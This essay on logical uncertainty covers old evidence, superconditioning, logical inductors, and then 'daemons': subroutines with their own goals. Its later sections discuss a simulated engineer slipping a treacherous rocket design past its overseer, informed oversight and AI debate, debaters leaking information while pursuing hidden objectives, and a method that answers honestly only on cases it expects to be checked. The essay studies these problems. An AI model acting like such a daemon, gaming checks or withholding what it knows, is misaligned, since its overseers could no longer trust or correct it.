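In 1915 Einstein showed that his gravitational field equations explain a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. The shift seems to be strong evidence for the equations, but astronomers had known about it for decades, so its probability was already 1 and conditioning on it changes nothing. Clark Glymour raised this *problem of old evidence* in 1980. As Pettigrew recounts, Daniel Garber answered in 1983 that Einstein had learned the logical fact that the equations entail the shift.

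Let H be the equations and E the shift. One might try to represent the new knowledge as "H is false or E is true", but that excludes only the case where H is true and E is false. Since E was certain, this case already had probability zero. Garber instead treats "H entails E" as a separate sentence, L, with a probability of its own, and conditions on L. Some invented numbers show how this can help:

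| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| H is false | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Before the calculation, H has probability 0.20 and L has probability 0.40. Learning L raises H to 0.15/0.40, or about 0.38.

Coherence allows this result but does not require it. If we swap the two numbers in the top row, the probability of H still starts at 0.20, but learning L lowers it to 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. Garber's account shows how a logical discovery could support a theory, but it needs a further reason why Einstein's probabilities should have resembled the first table and not the second.

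Garber's rule also requires the person to understand L, which means knowing that if L and H are both true, E must be true. Pettigrew points out that someone who doesn't know this cannot learn it by conditioning on H, E or L, because none of these sentences expresses it. A fourth sentence could express it, but the person would then have to learn what that sentence meant.

### Learning something one had no sentence for

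Pettigrew keeps ordinary conditioning for cases in which the person already had a probability for the sentence they learn. For the other cases, he uses a more general rule called *superconditioning*:

1. Write the old probabilities as a weighted average of the personally possible worlds, where each sentence's probability is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true.
2. Remove the worlds that the new reasoning excludes.
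3. Scale up the remaining weights so that they add to 1, and read off the new probabilities.

In his example, someone fills in a truth table to see whether A and B are both true, and finds that they are not both true.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight: A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Weight: only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Weight: only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Weight: neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |
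| Probability of A | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| Probability of B | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| Probability of "A or B" | 3/4 | 7/10 |

The argument for this rule is another Dutch book. If someone plans to revise their beliefs in any other way, a bookmaker can offer them some bets before they learn and some afterwards that together lose them money in every personally possible world. Pettigrew also argues, without using bets, that for anyone with a different plan, some other combination of earlier and later beliefs would be closer to the truth overall in every one of those worlds.

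In the example, the old probabilities fit only one set of weights, but Pettigrew notes that old probabilities often fit many. Suppose a person gives A and B probability 1/2 each, has no opinion about combinations of them, and then learns that they are not both false. A's new probability is 1/2 if all the person's weight was on "only A" and "only B", 1 if it was all on "both" and "neither", and can be anything in between for other weights. Superconditioning therefore constrains the new probabilities very little for people who have opinions about only a few sentences, who are also the people most likely to need it.

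Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper object that Hacking's approach doesn't describe what people with limited reasoning ability can and cannot infer. Pettigrew partly agrees. His rule applies once reasoning has excluded a world, and he leaves it to others to explain how reasoning excludes it.

People also make mistakes when they reason. The philosopher David Christensen has discussed a case in which someone derives a complicated logical truth and then receives evidence that their reasoning is unreliable. Schwarz, in *Christensen on ideal rationality*, is inclined to agree that an ordinary thinker should become less confident. He denies that an ideally coherent agent should, because its certainty about the logical truth never came from reasoning. For everyone else, a computed answer is fallible evidence about the true one. Neither conditioning nor superconditioning allows for this,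 because neither rule can lower a sentence's probability once it reaches 1.

### Knowing something without being able to use it

The case of the thousand-step proof suggests that the trouble may come from giving each person a single set of probabilities. Elga and Rayo (2021) argue this more generally in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. It seems irrational to think "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny", so a rational person should at least respect obvious entailments. But a long proof is a chain of obvious entailments. If each line is at least as probable as the line before, the last is at least as probable as the first, even if the connection between them is very hard to see. A single set of probabilities that respects every obvious entailment must therefore also respect many that are far from obvious.

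Elga and Rayo's solution is to allow one person several sets of probabilities, each for different circumstances. Imagine two people looking for a six-letter English word that ends in MT. Both can spell "dreamt", and both would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT, but only one thinks of it. The other can use that information when writing an essay but not when solving the puzzle. Elga and Rayo represent such a person with a table in which each row pairs a circumstance, such as "working on the puzzle, with 'dreamt' in mind", with a coherent set of probabilities. In each row, the person has to respect only the entailments that are obvious among the sentences they have in mind in that circumstance.

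Updating happens when the person's attention moves. Whatever logical information is obvious in the new circumstance becomes available everywhere, and every row conditions on it. In their example, Professor Moriarty offers John Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

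At first Watson thinks the sentence might well be true. Then he works through its parts and sees that "(S and not W) or S" is equivalent to S, that "(S and W) or W" is equivalent to W, and that the remaining part rules out W and S both being true. He conditions all his rows on each of these steps. By the end they all give the sentence probability zero, so he declines the bet.

This model keeps conditioning as its update rule and still represents reasoning as taking time, by treating what Watson learns as information about how words like "and" work. That treatment fits Watson better than Gottlob Frege, whose system of mathematics Bertrand Russell showed to be inconsistent in 1902, because Frege seems to have been wrong about mathematics and not merely about language. Elga and Rayo reply that a belief belongs to the whole table and need not appear as a high probability in any one row.

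The simple version of the model can also require too much of people. In an example from Dogramaci, a card player considers only the claims "it's an ace" and "it's a heart", and correctly assigns them probabilities of 4/52 and 13/52, with 1/52 to both being true. The model then requires the player to assign exactly 16/52 to "it's an ace or a heart", although many people would need a moment to work that out.

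In *Logical omniscience* (2026), Schwarz agrees that the problem is often one of access but doubts that existing models of it are good enough. He describes making a chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two moves. If someone explained the sequence, no step would be new to him, since he already knew where the bishop could go and how he could reply. He finds it unhelpful to say that he gave some probability to an impossible world in which his move was safe, because there is no plausible way to fill in what happens in that world. Splitting his knowledge into fragments comes closer, but he knows of no fragmentation model that explains why people can typically combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight. Information might also be in the wrong format or hard to find, and Schwarz is unsure whether any simple general theory could cover all the ways retrieval fails.

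Lack of access describes the crossword and the chess move well, since a prompt or a short explanation is enough, but it doesn't fit the 10^100th digit of π. Someone who knows a definition of π already has everything that determines the digit, but they don't have time to compute it, and no prompt or better way of organizing what they know would help.

### Prices that change without conditioning

A logical inductor's prices change from day to day without following any of these rules. The market from Garrabrant and colleagues finds each day's prices by balancing the traders' orders, not by conditioning yesterday's prices on what the deductive process has just released.

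In the earlier example of a buyer and a seller with three dollars each, the price of φ stayed at 50 cents after the process released φ, until the seller ran out of money. Conditioning on φ would have raised its price to a dollar immediately. Prices can also change on a day when the process releases nothing new, because the traders have had longer to compute and may have found a pattern. Conditioning would not change prices on such a day, since there would be nothing new to condition on.

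Conditioning does have a use within a single day. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of φ given ψ in the usual way, as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ on the same day. They cap the result at 1 because early in the process "φ and ψ" may be priced higher than ψ alone. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs one cent, the uncapped formula would give φ a conditional probability of 1,200%.

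Even so, their theorem *Closure Under Conditioning* shows that conditional prices behave well in the long run. If we replace each day's prices in a logical inductor with that day's prices conditional on a sentence ψ, we get a logical inductor for the original theory with ψ as an extra axiom. The theorem also covers any efficiently computable infinite list of sentences ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on, where the prices on day n are conditional on the first n sentences together. For instance, we could start with a logical inductor that has only the rules of logic, condition it on more and more of the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and get a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic.

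The proof relies on a conditional bet. Suppose that ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents, so the conditional price of φ is 60 cents. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 30 cents and sells 0.6 of a share of ψ, which brings in 30 cents. If ψ is false, both holdings are worthless and the trader breaks even. If ψ is true, the trader owes 60 cents and holds a share that pays a dollar if φ is true, which is equivalent to having bought φ for 60 cents. A trader that could exploit the conditional prices could therefore use such bets to exploit the original market, which no efficient trader can do.

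### Why the true answers fall outside the theorem

It would be useful to condition on the answers to hard questions before computing them. Let Q_n be the nth in a list of yes-or-no questions, written as a sentence that is quick to write down, and let A_n be whichever of Q_n and "not Q_n" is true. Closure Under Conditioning covers the list A₁, A₂, A₃, … only if some program can write down A_n in time polynomial in n. But writing down A_n means answering the question. If that takes more than polynomial time, the list is not efficiently computable, and the theorem does not cover conditioning on the nth answer by day n. This limit follows from the theorem's condition, but Garrabrant and colleagues do not state it as part of the theorem.

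Some lists of questions are provably computable but too slow to answer in polynomial time. One example starts with a numbered list of all programs in which each program, or a copy with useless lines added, appears infinitely often. Q_n is the claim that program n prints "yes" within 2^n steps when given n as input. Running program n for 2^n steps settles Q_n, but no polynomial-time program can answer every Q_n. As in the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, we could turn such a program into another that would have to contradict its own output.

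The proof of Closure Under Conditioning fails for such a list in two places. The trader's orders must name the sentences it is conditioning on, and it can't write down A_n in time. The proof also requires the price of the conjunction of those sentences to stay above some fixed positive amount. That holds for any efficiently computable list that is consistent with the theory, but it may fail for unpredictable answers. If the market priced fifty open questions like fifty coin tosses, the price of the correct set of answers would be 2^(−50) dollars. A conditional price would then be the ratio of two amounts of about that size, so a tiny error in either could change it completely. The guarantee therefore no longer applies, though conditioning might still work if someone supplied the answers.

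The theorem does apply to a single question. Let ψ be the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is even. The prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor, and so do the prices conditional on "not ψ". One of these conflicts with arithmetic but still satisfies the criterion, because once the deductive process settles the digit, no plausible worlds remain for that market, and so there is none in which a trader's gains could keep growing. A reasoner can look up both sets of conditional prices today, but it can't use the theorem to choose between them.

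A reasoner can make a list of true answers meet the theorem's conditions again by waiting for each answer. It works through the questions in the background and adds an answer to the list only when it has finished computing it. On days when no answer is ready, it adds a trivial truth, such as 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues use similar padding in their proof. The padded list is efficiently computable, so the reasoner may condition on it, but the answers now arrive late. If the kth question takes about 2^k steps, as in the list above, its answer joins the list only after the reasoner has run those steps.

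| Steps available on day m | Day of the 20th answer | Day of the 50th answer |
|---|---|---|
| m | about 1 million | about 10^15 |
| m² | about 1,000 | about 34 million |

A higher power of m would make these days come earlier, but for any fixed power the wait for the kth answer still eventually grows exponentially. By the time an answer arrives, an efficient trader could also have computed it and started trading on it, so conditioning can't bring the answer into the market much sooner than trading could.

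### What today's price implies about later prices

A market's prices can't reflect an answer that no efficient trader could have found yet, but they can reflect that an answer is coming. Let f be a *deferral function*, meaning that for each day n, f(n) is a later day that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). The price that the market will set on day f(n) is the output of a known program, so it is a logical fact, and on day n traders can already buy and sell shares in sentences about it.

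Garrabrant and colleagues use the prices of these sentences to define an expected later price. A coarse version averages today's prices for four sentences, which state that the later price will be above 0, 25, 50 and 75 cents. If these sentences cost 100, 60, 30 and 10 cents, the expected later price is 50 cents. The real definition uses n sentences on day n, so it becomes more precise over time.

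The theorem called *No Expected Net Update* states that, for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences, the difference between the two sides of the following line shrinks to zero as n grows:

P_n(φ_n) ≈ the price of φ_n that the market expects, on day n, for day f(n)

Suppose the claims that certain remote digits of π are 7s each cost ten cents on day n, and each will cost almost a dollar or almost nothing by day f(n). For large n, the market on day n must then assign a probability of about 10% to the higher price and about 90% to the lower one. A 90-cent rise one time in ten cancels out a ten-cent fall the other nine times, so the market's expected change is zero even though every price will change. The ten-cent price is right on average but doesn't indicate which digits are 7s.

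A trader could profit if the price of φ_n kept differing from its expected later price. Suppose φ_n costs 10 cents and its expected later price is 15 cents. The trader buys a share of φ_n for 10 cents and sells the bundle of sentences about its later price for 15 cents. On day f(n) it sells the share at that day's price. When the process settles the sentences in the bundle, the trader owes almost exactly what it received for the share, so it keeps about five cents whichever way the price went. So if an efficient method could predict the later prices, today's prices would already be close to them for large enough n.

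When a coherent reasoner learns from observation, its current probability equals the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose a detective thinks she has a 30% chance of finding a clue. Finding it would make her 90% sure that Miss Scarlet is guilty, and looking without finding it would leave her 20% sure. Her current probability of guilt must then be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. This follows from the arithmetic of conditioning. No such formula connects a logical inductor's prices on two different days, but the traders still make them agree on average.

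Agreement on average would be compatible with later prices that were mostly noise. If the price of every claim about a remote digit were going to jump at random to either zero or 20 cents, the expected later price would still be ten cents. A further theorem, *Self-Trust*, rules out a market that regards its own later prices in this way. Roughly, it states that

today's probability of φ, given that its later price will be above p, is at least p.

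In the digit example, the claim that the digit is a 7 costs ten cents on day n. But conditional on the claim's price being above 95 cents on day f(n), the market on day n must give it a probability of at least 95%, with an error that vanishes as n grows. If a share that pays out when the later price is above 95 cents costs ten cents, then a share that also requires the digit to be a 7 must cost at least about 9.5 cents.

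The exact theorem has to allow for sentences about the later price. For example, the sentence "On day f(n), this sentence will cost less than 50 cents" is false if its price that day is 50 cents or more. Given such a price, the right probability today is zero, but the rough statement above would require at least one half. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by replacing the sharp cut-off at p with one that phases in over a small range of prices. The market then assigns the sentence a probability of about one half given a later price *extremely close* to 50 cents, but near zero given a price of *exactly* 50 cents. It therefore defers to its later prices unless it can already tell they will be wrong.

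But a reasoner would have to know a later price on day n to act on it then. The definition of a logical inductor gives no faster way to find that price than computing the market's prices up to day f(n).

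## When a subroutine knows the fact first

A logical inductor waits for many answers because no part of it has worked them out yet. But sometimes a *subroutine*, a computation run inside a larger reasoner, already holds a result that the larger reasoner's beliefs don't reflect. The reasoner has then done the computation without benefiting from it. *Embedded Agency* describes the broader problem that a reasoner within the world is made of parts, which can work against each other.

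### Asking a simulated engineer

On 11 February 2017 Jessica Taylor, a researcher in agent foundations, posted a short model of the problem. Agent A wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It could think about rockets directly, or it could simulate a civilisation of better engineers, B, and ask B for a design. B may have its own reasons to supply a working rocket, but it might also put robots on board to pursue B's aims after they arrive. In discussions of this problem, a *daemon* is a subroutine like B, an agent that runs inside a larger computation and has its own goals.

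Taylor found A's position odd. A carries out every step of B's thinking, so it is hard to see why A should do better by asking B than by thinking about rockets itself.

Her model reduces a rocket design to a string of bits, r. The number s(r) measures how well the rocket flies and t(r) measures how treacherous it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The two agents value a design as follows:

A's payoff = s(r) − 0.1 × t(r)

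B's payoff = s(r) + 0.1 × t(r)

To make good designs hard to find, Taylor uses a *hash function*, a procedure that turns any string into another string that looks random. For a good hash function, nobody knows a better way to get a particular kind of output than to try one input after another. A rocket works if the hash of r starts with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if r itself starts with a 1. B begins with two working strings, a harmless r₀ and a treacherous r₁, and A begins with neither. (Taylor's text states the condition on the pair as "h(r0)=h(r1)=1". This must be a slip for the 100 zeros, since otherwise neither string need work.)

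| Design that A uses | Works? | Treacherous? | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₀ | yes | no | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| r₁ | yes | yes | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| A random string starting with 0 | almost certainly not | no | about 0 | about 0 |

On its own, A would need about 2^100 tries to find a working string, or some 40,000 years at 10^18 tries a second, but it can check a string with a single hash. So B sends r₁, and A confirms that the string's hash starts with 100 zeros and uses it, because 0.9 is much better than nothing. Taylor assumes that both agents follow causal decision theory, which here means that A takes the best option still open to it once B has sent its message. A therefore can't get r₀ by threatening to refuse r₁.

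B gains its advantage by choosing which of two true facts to report, without deceiving A about anything. A can see the first bit of r₁ and can tell that the design is treacherous. If A could see both strings, it would ignore B's message and use r₀.

A can find both strings with little extra computation if B's memory holds them in plain form at some point. While running B, A can watch the memory and hash every string of the right length that appears there. If the strings are 256 bits long, each bit that B writes belongs to at most 256 strings of that length, so A computes at most 256 hashes per bit written. This slows the simulation by a fixed factor, which is negligible compared with 2^100 tries.

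In Taylor's model, B receives the pair without having to search for it. A version of B that had to search might try only strings that start with 1, and would then never find r₀. Reading B's memory would give A nothing better than r₁. But A could have run the same search over strings that start with 0, using the same amount of computation and without B. A is at a disadvantage only if B has a way of finding designs that A can neither read off nor redirect to its own goals. Taylor names this as the main way her hope could fail. The fastest way to settle some facts might be to simulate agents with other values, with no means of learning directly from their thoughts. That would count against the *orthogonality thesis*, the view that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

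### What the traders don't pass on

Taylor pointed out that logical inductors have a version of this problem. A trader can compute that a sentence is true long before the deductive process outputs it, but the trader conveys this only through its orders, which she compares to B's messages.

A trader that has computed a logical fact can have very little influence on the market price. In the construction that Garrabrant and colleagues give, a trader's influence depends on its place in the list of traders. Suppose trader 100 has computed that φ is true and buys shares of φ, while trader 5 has guessed wrongly and sells the same number. Trader 5's order counts for 2^95 (about 4 × 10^28) times as much until trader 5 runs out of money.

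An order also leaves out most of what the trader has computed. A trader that has found two factors of a 300-digit number can buy shares in "this number is composite". The purchase may push up the price, but the order doesn't include the factors, so any other trader that needs them has to find them itself.

Taylor suggested that one might design an algorithm that updates on every logical fact computed while it runs. No subroutine would then have information that the whole reasoner lacked.

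It is easy, in a literal sense, to give a reasoner all the facts its subroutine has established. Each step of a program's run settles some statement, such as "after step 5,000, cell 12 of the memory holds a 1", and the reasoner could add these statements to its deductive process as it goes. Together they imply all of the subroutine's facts, so a logically omniscient reasoner would need nothing else. Any other reasoner still has to work out what the cells represent, such as which ones hold a rocket design, because the record of the run doesn't label them.

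### An exchange about an opaque method

Two comments under Taylor's post disagree about how serious this is. The first suggests that even an idealised reasoner might sensibly treat a method it doesn't understand as a hostile agent with private information. Suppose the reasoner can solve a problem of size n exactly in about 2^n steps, while an opaque method approximates the answer in about n² steps with a small but unknown bias. For n = 60, the method takes about 3,600 steps instead of about 10^18, so the reasoner will want to use it even without understanding how it works.

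According to the reply, it is strange for the approximation to reflect logical facts that the reasoner doesn't know. The reasoner must have some reason to believe that the opaque method approximates the exact one, and the reply suggests that this reason would probably also let the reasoner learn those facts.

The commenter then concedes that this seems likely, but warns that learning those facts "might take similarly unreasonable time". Sharing the information with the whole inductor would probably be possible, but would conflict with making the inductor run efficiently. As a hint of why, the commenter points to the questions of whether P equals NP and whether EXPTIME equals NEXPTIME.

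How much the reasoner can learn depends on why it trusts the method. A proof that the method is never wrong by more than 1% limits the error in every case, but may not show how the method works. A record of past successes supports some confidence in the next answer, but doesn't show how the method works either. In both cases the reasoner can adopt the method's output at a suitable probability without working out anything else. The warning about unreasonable time seems right about certainty, since proving a particular answer may well take 2^n steps, but it is less convincing about belief.

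The appeal to P and NP is weaker. If finding a solution is harder than checking one, that explains why A would want B's help, but not why B's results should be hard to pass on, because B has already done the searching and A only has to check. In the hash example, finding a solution is far harder than checking one, yet A can check B's answer by computing one hash.

The remaining computation goes into certifying a result that has no short evidence, or interpreting one that the subroutine stores in an unreadable form. Complexity theory is relevant to both, though P versus NP is not quite the right question for either. For example, a salesman wants to visit n towns and return home, and asks whether any route is shorter than 1,000 km. The best-known exact method takes about n² × 2^n steps. Suppose an opaque subroutine answers yes or no in about n² steps.

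### Answers that come with evidence

If the subroutine returns yes and prints a route, the reasoner can check the answer by adding up the distances, which takes sixty additions for sixty towns. The sum is the same however the subroutine found the route, even if the subroutine is hostile.

If the subroutine returns "no", there may be no short evidence for it to print. No known form of short evidence is always available when every route is too long, and most complexity theorists think none exists. The exact conjecture is that NP differs from *coNP*, the class of questions in which every "no" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Some individual cases may still have short evidence. For example, the roads out of one remote village could be so long that they rule out a short route on their own.

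Evidence that a design works also doesn't show that it is safe. A test flight could establish that B's rocket reaches Neptune without revealing the robots on board. Taylor keeps her model simple by making treachery visible in the first bit of the string, but treachery in a real design might be harder to detect than the design was to find.

### Questioning a stronger reasoner

A conversation can sometimes take the place of evidence. In an *interactive proof*, a *verifier* with little computing time asks a *prover* random questions. The prover has much more time and may be lying. A prover who starts with a false claim has to defend it with further false claims, until one of them is simple enough for the verifier to check.

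Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a method of this kind in 1990 for claims about very long sums. As a small example, let g(x, y) = x + 2xy. When x and y are each 0 or 1, the four values of g are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which add up to 4. Suppose a dishonest prover says the total is 5. All arithmetic below uses remainders after division by 101.

1. The verifier asks for a formula in x for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The true formula is 4x, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4, which would expose the lie. So the prover sends 5x.
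2. The verifier picks a random x, say 37. The prover's formula gives 84, so the prover now has to defend the claim that g(37, 0) + g(37, 1) = 84. The true value is 47.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in y for g(37, y). The truth, 37 + 74y, doesn't fit the claim, so the prover sends 10 + 64y, which does.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 20, and computes g(37, 20) itself. It gets 2, while the prover's formula gives 78.

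The prover escapes detection only if the verifier picks a number at which the false formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one of the 101 numbers, so the chance of this over two rounds is below 2%, and a larger prime than 101 makes it negligible. With 60 variables the sum has about 10^18 terms, but the verifier asks only 60 questions and computes g once. One can rewrite the claim that no route is shorter than 1,000 km as a claim that a sum of this kind is zero, so a fairly short conversation could establish a "no" answer that has no known short evidence.

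An honest prover, however, needs the partial sums, and computing them takes exponentially many steps by any known method. The opaque subroutine runs in n² steps, so it can't answer the verifier's questions even if its "no" is correct. It may not be able to answer questions at all, because nobody built it to. In other interactive proofs, the prover does only modestly more work than the original program, but these proofs establish that a certain program printed a certain answer, which a reasoner that ran the program already knows.

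Another approach lets a second strong party look for faults. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 for supervising AI, two systems argue over an answer in front of a judge with much less computing power. They break the question into smaller ones until the judge can settle one directly. For instance, a dispute over a large change to a program might come down to which version of a library the program uses.

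*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in this approach that appeared in experiments in 2020. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims that are too hard for anyone to settle. At least one subclaim must be false, and both debaters may know this, but the honest one can't find which. In an earlier protocol, the debaters avoided this problem by writing out the whole argument in a form the judge could check, but the approach then saves much less work.

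In the new protocol, Alice breaks the question into subclaims and Bob only assigns a probability to each. Alice must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. If neither of them can locate a mistake, Bob wins. The paper proves that Bob can produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. Bob resembles the market in logical induction in that he doesn't have to know which subclaim is false, as long as his opponent can't profit from his ignorance.

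The price is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 independent subclaims, all of them true and all of them needed, and Bob gives each a probability of 99%. The conclusion then has a probability of about 37%, though no single number is far off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest Alice only if she can find a *stable* argument, one in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. An argument that needs any 80 of the 100 subclaims would survive Bob's doubts easily. (A revision of July 2026 corrects the definition of stability, after three of the paper's authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.)

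The main results also cover only questions where both "yes" and "no" have checkable evidence, and the judge's opinions count as part of the check. As far as anyone knows, the traveling salesman question is not generally one of them.

Even a debate that reaches the right answer may not deal with B. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies debaters that follow the rules and answer honestly while pursuing a hidden objective, and finds that they can still disclose undesirable information through the transcript. B was honest in a similar sense when it told A that r₁ would work.

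### Learning the bias from a track record

Without evidence or a cooperative prover, the reasoner can still compare the opaque method's past answers with the truth. Garrabrant and colleagues have a theorem for this, *Unbiasedness From Feedback*. It concerns an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, each of which the theory can prove or refute. Let T_i be 1 if φ_i is true and 0 if it is false. As in the theorem about pseudorandom sequences, a weighting rule gives day i a weight w_i. The average amount by which the market overprices the selected sentences, up to day n, is

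bias = [sum of w_i × (P_i(φ_i) − T_i)] / [sum of w_i]

The theorem is that this bias tends to zero if feedback arrives in time. Feedback arrives in time if there is an increasing deferral function f such that the rule puts weight only on days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and the truth of each selected sentence can be computed in a number of steps at most proportional to the next selected day.

In our example, φ_i could be the claim that no route is short enough in the ith case, and the rule could select cases in which the opaque method outputs "no". Suppose the market prices these claims at 90 cents and only 80% of them turn out to be true. A trader that sells one share at a time, waiting for each result before selling the next, gains ten cents a share on average. The market therefore can't keep the price at 90 cents forever. Its prices have to adjust to how often the method's "no" is correct,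 which doesn't require learning how the method works.

The condition on feedback makes this very slow for hard questions. If settling the case on day m takes 2^m steps, the next selected day can't come much before day 2^m. Starting from day 4, the selected days could be 4, 16, 65,536 and then 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. The days could be closer together if the questions took only polynomial time, but then an efficient trader could answer each question the day it came up, without needing the method's track record.

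A practical reasoner would test the method on small cases instead. Twenty towns take about 400 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Suppose the reasoner solves 1,000 cases of each size in which the method said no, and gets these (invented) results:

| Number of towns | "No" answers that were right | Prediction: lose 1 point per 5 towns | Prediction: lose 2 points per doubling |
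|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 15 | 95% | 95% | 94.8% |
| 20 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 200 | unknown | 58% | 87% |

Both patterns fit the small cases. With 1,000 cases of each size, chance moves the measured percentages by about 0.7 of a point, so the reasoner can't distinguish 95% from 94.8%. At 30 towns the two predictions would still differ by less than one point, and each case would take about 2,300 times as many steps as a case with 20 towns. For 200 towns, the reasoner has to choose between 58% and 87% on other grounds, such as a theory of why the method makes mistakes.

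A hostile method could also distinguish small cases from large ones. It could answer correctly up to 30 towns, where the reasoner might check, and give a false answer for one case with 200. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a single mistake doesn't change an average over infinitely many cases. The reasoner could test the method on large cases built so that their answers are known in advance, as the maker of a time-lock puzzle does, but this works only if the method can't recognise those cases.

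### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the work on the presumption of independence, has studied the same difficulty in training AI systems. An overseer scores an agent's proposed actions, and the agent learns to get high scores. The overseer has *informed oversight* if it can find out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is.

*Informed oversight*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states the aim more formally. Let U(y) be the true value of an action y to the overseer, and let B(y) be the score the overseer gives it. If B(y) is an *efficient estimate* of U(y) relative to the agent, meaning roughly that the agent can't predict which way the score is wrong, then from the agent's point of view, seeking high scores is the same as seeking high value. Suppose an overseer in A's position can't detect treachery and scores both r₀ and r₁ at 1.0. The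 agent knows the score for r₁ is 0.1 too high, so the estimate isn't efficient, and the agent has no incentive to offer r₀.

According to Arbital, the problem can remain even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. An overseer that can work out most things faster than the agent may still not have worked out the particular thing that the agent has. *Informed oversight* discusses letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action, which is close to Taylor's suggestion for logical inductors. The overseer could then use all the information the agent has. To do so, it must understand something about how the agent's mind is organised, and according to the article, a solution that assumed less would be better.

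Another possibility is to reward the agent for explanations. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses Christiano's idea of rewarding the agent with the overseer's evaluation of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. This incentive can fail when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. Suppose r₁ gets an evaluation of 1.0 without an explanation, but 0.9 if the agent reveals that r₁ is treacherous. A bonus of 0.05 for the explanation brings the total to only 0.95, so the agent stays silent. A bonus of 0.2 would make it explain. But large bonuses also favour actions that are easy to explain over good ones, and nobody has shown how to choose a bonus that avoids both problems.

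A *universal* overseer, in Christiano's sense, doesn't have this problem. It *epistemically dominates* every computation in some large class, such as all those sufficiently smaller than itself. Roughly, an overseer dominates a computation if someone who learned the beliefs of both would still adopt the overseer's. In Taylor's model, A does not dominate B, because anyone who learned what B knows would switch from r₁ to r₀.

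The definition requires a way to say what a computation believes. A contrived code could read any fact into a long list of memory contents, and no overseer could match a computation that counts as knowing everything. But if a computation is credited only with facts it states outright, B could hide r₀ by never stating it. Universality therefore depends on which readings are reasonable, and the hard cases are computations that think very differently from the overseer. In discussing informed oversight, Christiano said that the overseer has to understand what facts the agent knows, which is less than understanding everything it does.

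He also argued that an overseer that makes sophisticated decisions itself usually understands why they work. He allowed exceptions for lucky finds and very powerful searches, and the hash example is such a search. The hash of r₁ starts with 100 zeros because that is how the calculation comes out, and there may be no further reason for an overseer to understand.

### Whether the shortest computation still contains an agent

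Christiano raised the related question of whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves some problem, such as predicting a person's behaviour to a given accuracy, could be a daemon.

Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit couldn't contain a daemon. A daemon that predicts well only because good predictions serve its aims has to use some gates to decide whether to predict well. A smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict well, with no ability to decide otherwise. By asking about the smallest circuit, Christiano set aside the difficulty of getting information out of a daemon, since the smallest circuit already reflects the best possible way of doing so, whether or not anyone could find it.

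The same computational problem arises if one tries to prove the claim by removing the unnecessary parts of a daemon. Someone may have obfuscated the daemon by rewriting its circuit so that its structure reveals very little about how it works. Christiano pointed out that no efficient procedure could then simplify it. In this case, as the comment on Taylor's post suggested, a subroutine's knowledge could remain inaccessible for reasons of complexity, because the computation is hard to interpret even after someone has run it. A reply to Christiano noted that his question requires only that a smaller circuit exist, so a proof might not need an efficient procedure.

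Some counterexamples are almost too easy, such as the task of taking the text of any program and printing the first million steps of its run. Even the smallest circuit for this task has to simulate an agent if it is given a program that simulates one. Christiano expected that a theorem would have to exclude problems with agents built into them. A more serious objection is that the smallest circuit might solve its problem by learning, and that this learning might produce a new optimiser that behaves well only while that serves its own goals. One later participant in the discussion found this a reasonably convincing reason to answer that the smallest circuit can contain a daemon.

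Twelve days after the rocket post, Taylor qualified her view in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, writing that her argument probably held in some cases but not "in full generality". She now thought the most efficient agents would probably contain daemons and spend part of their resources keeping them in check. She compared daemons to cancer in whales. A cancer that takes over a whale can't find food, and an organism that could do everything a whale does would need defences against cancer too. Similarly, daemons that took over an agent would have to deal with daemons of their own, so the problem needn't put one set of values at a special disadvantage.

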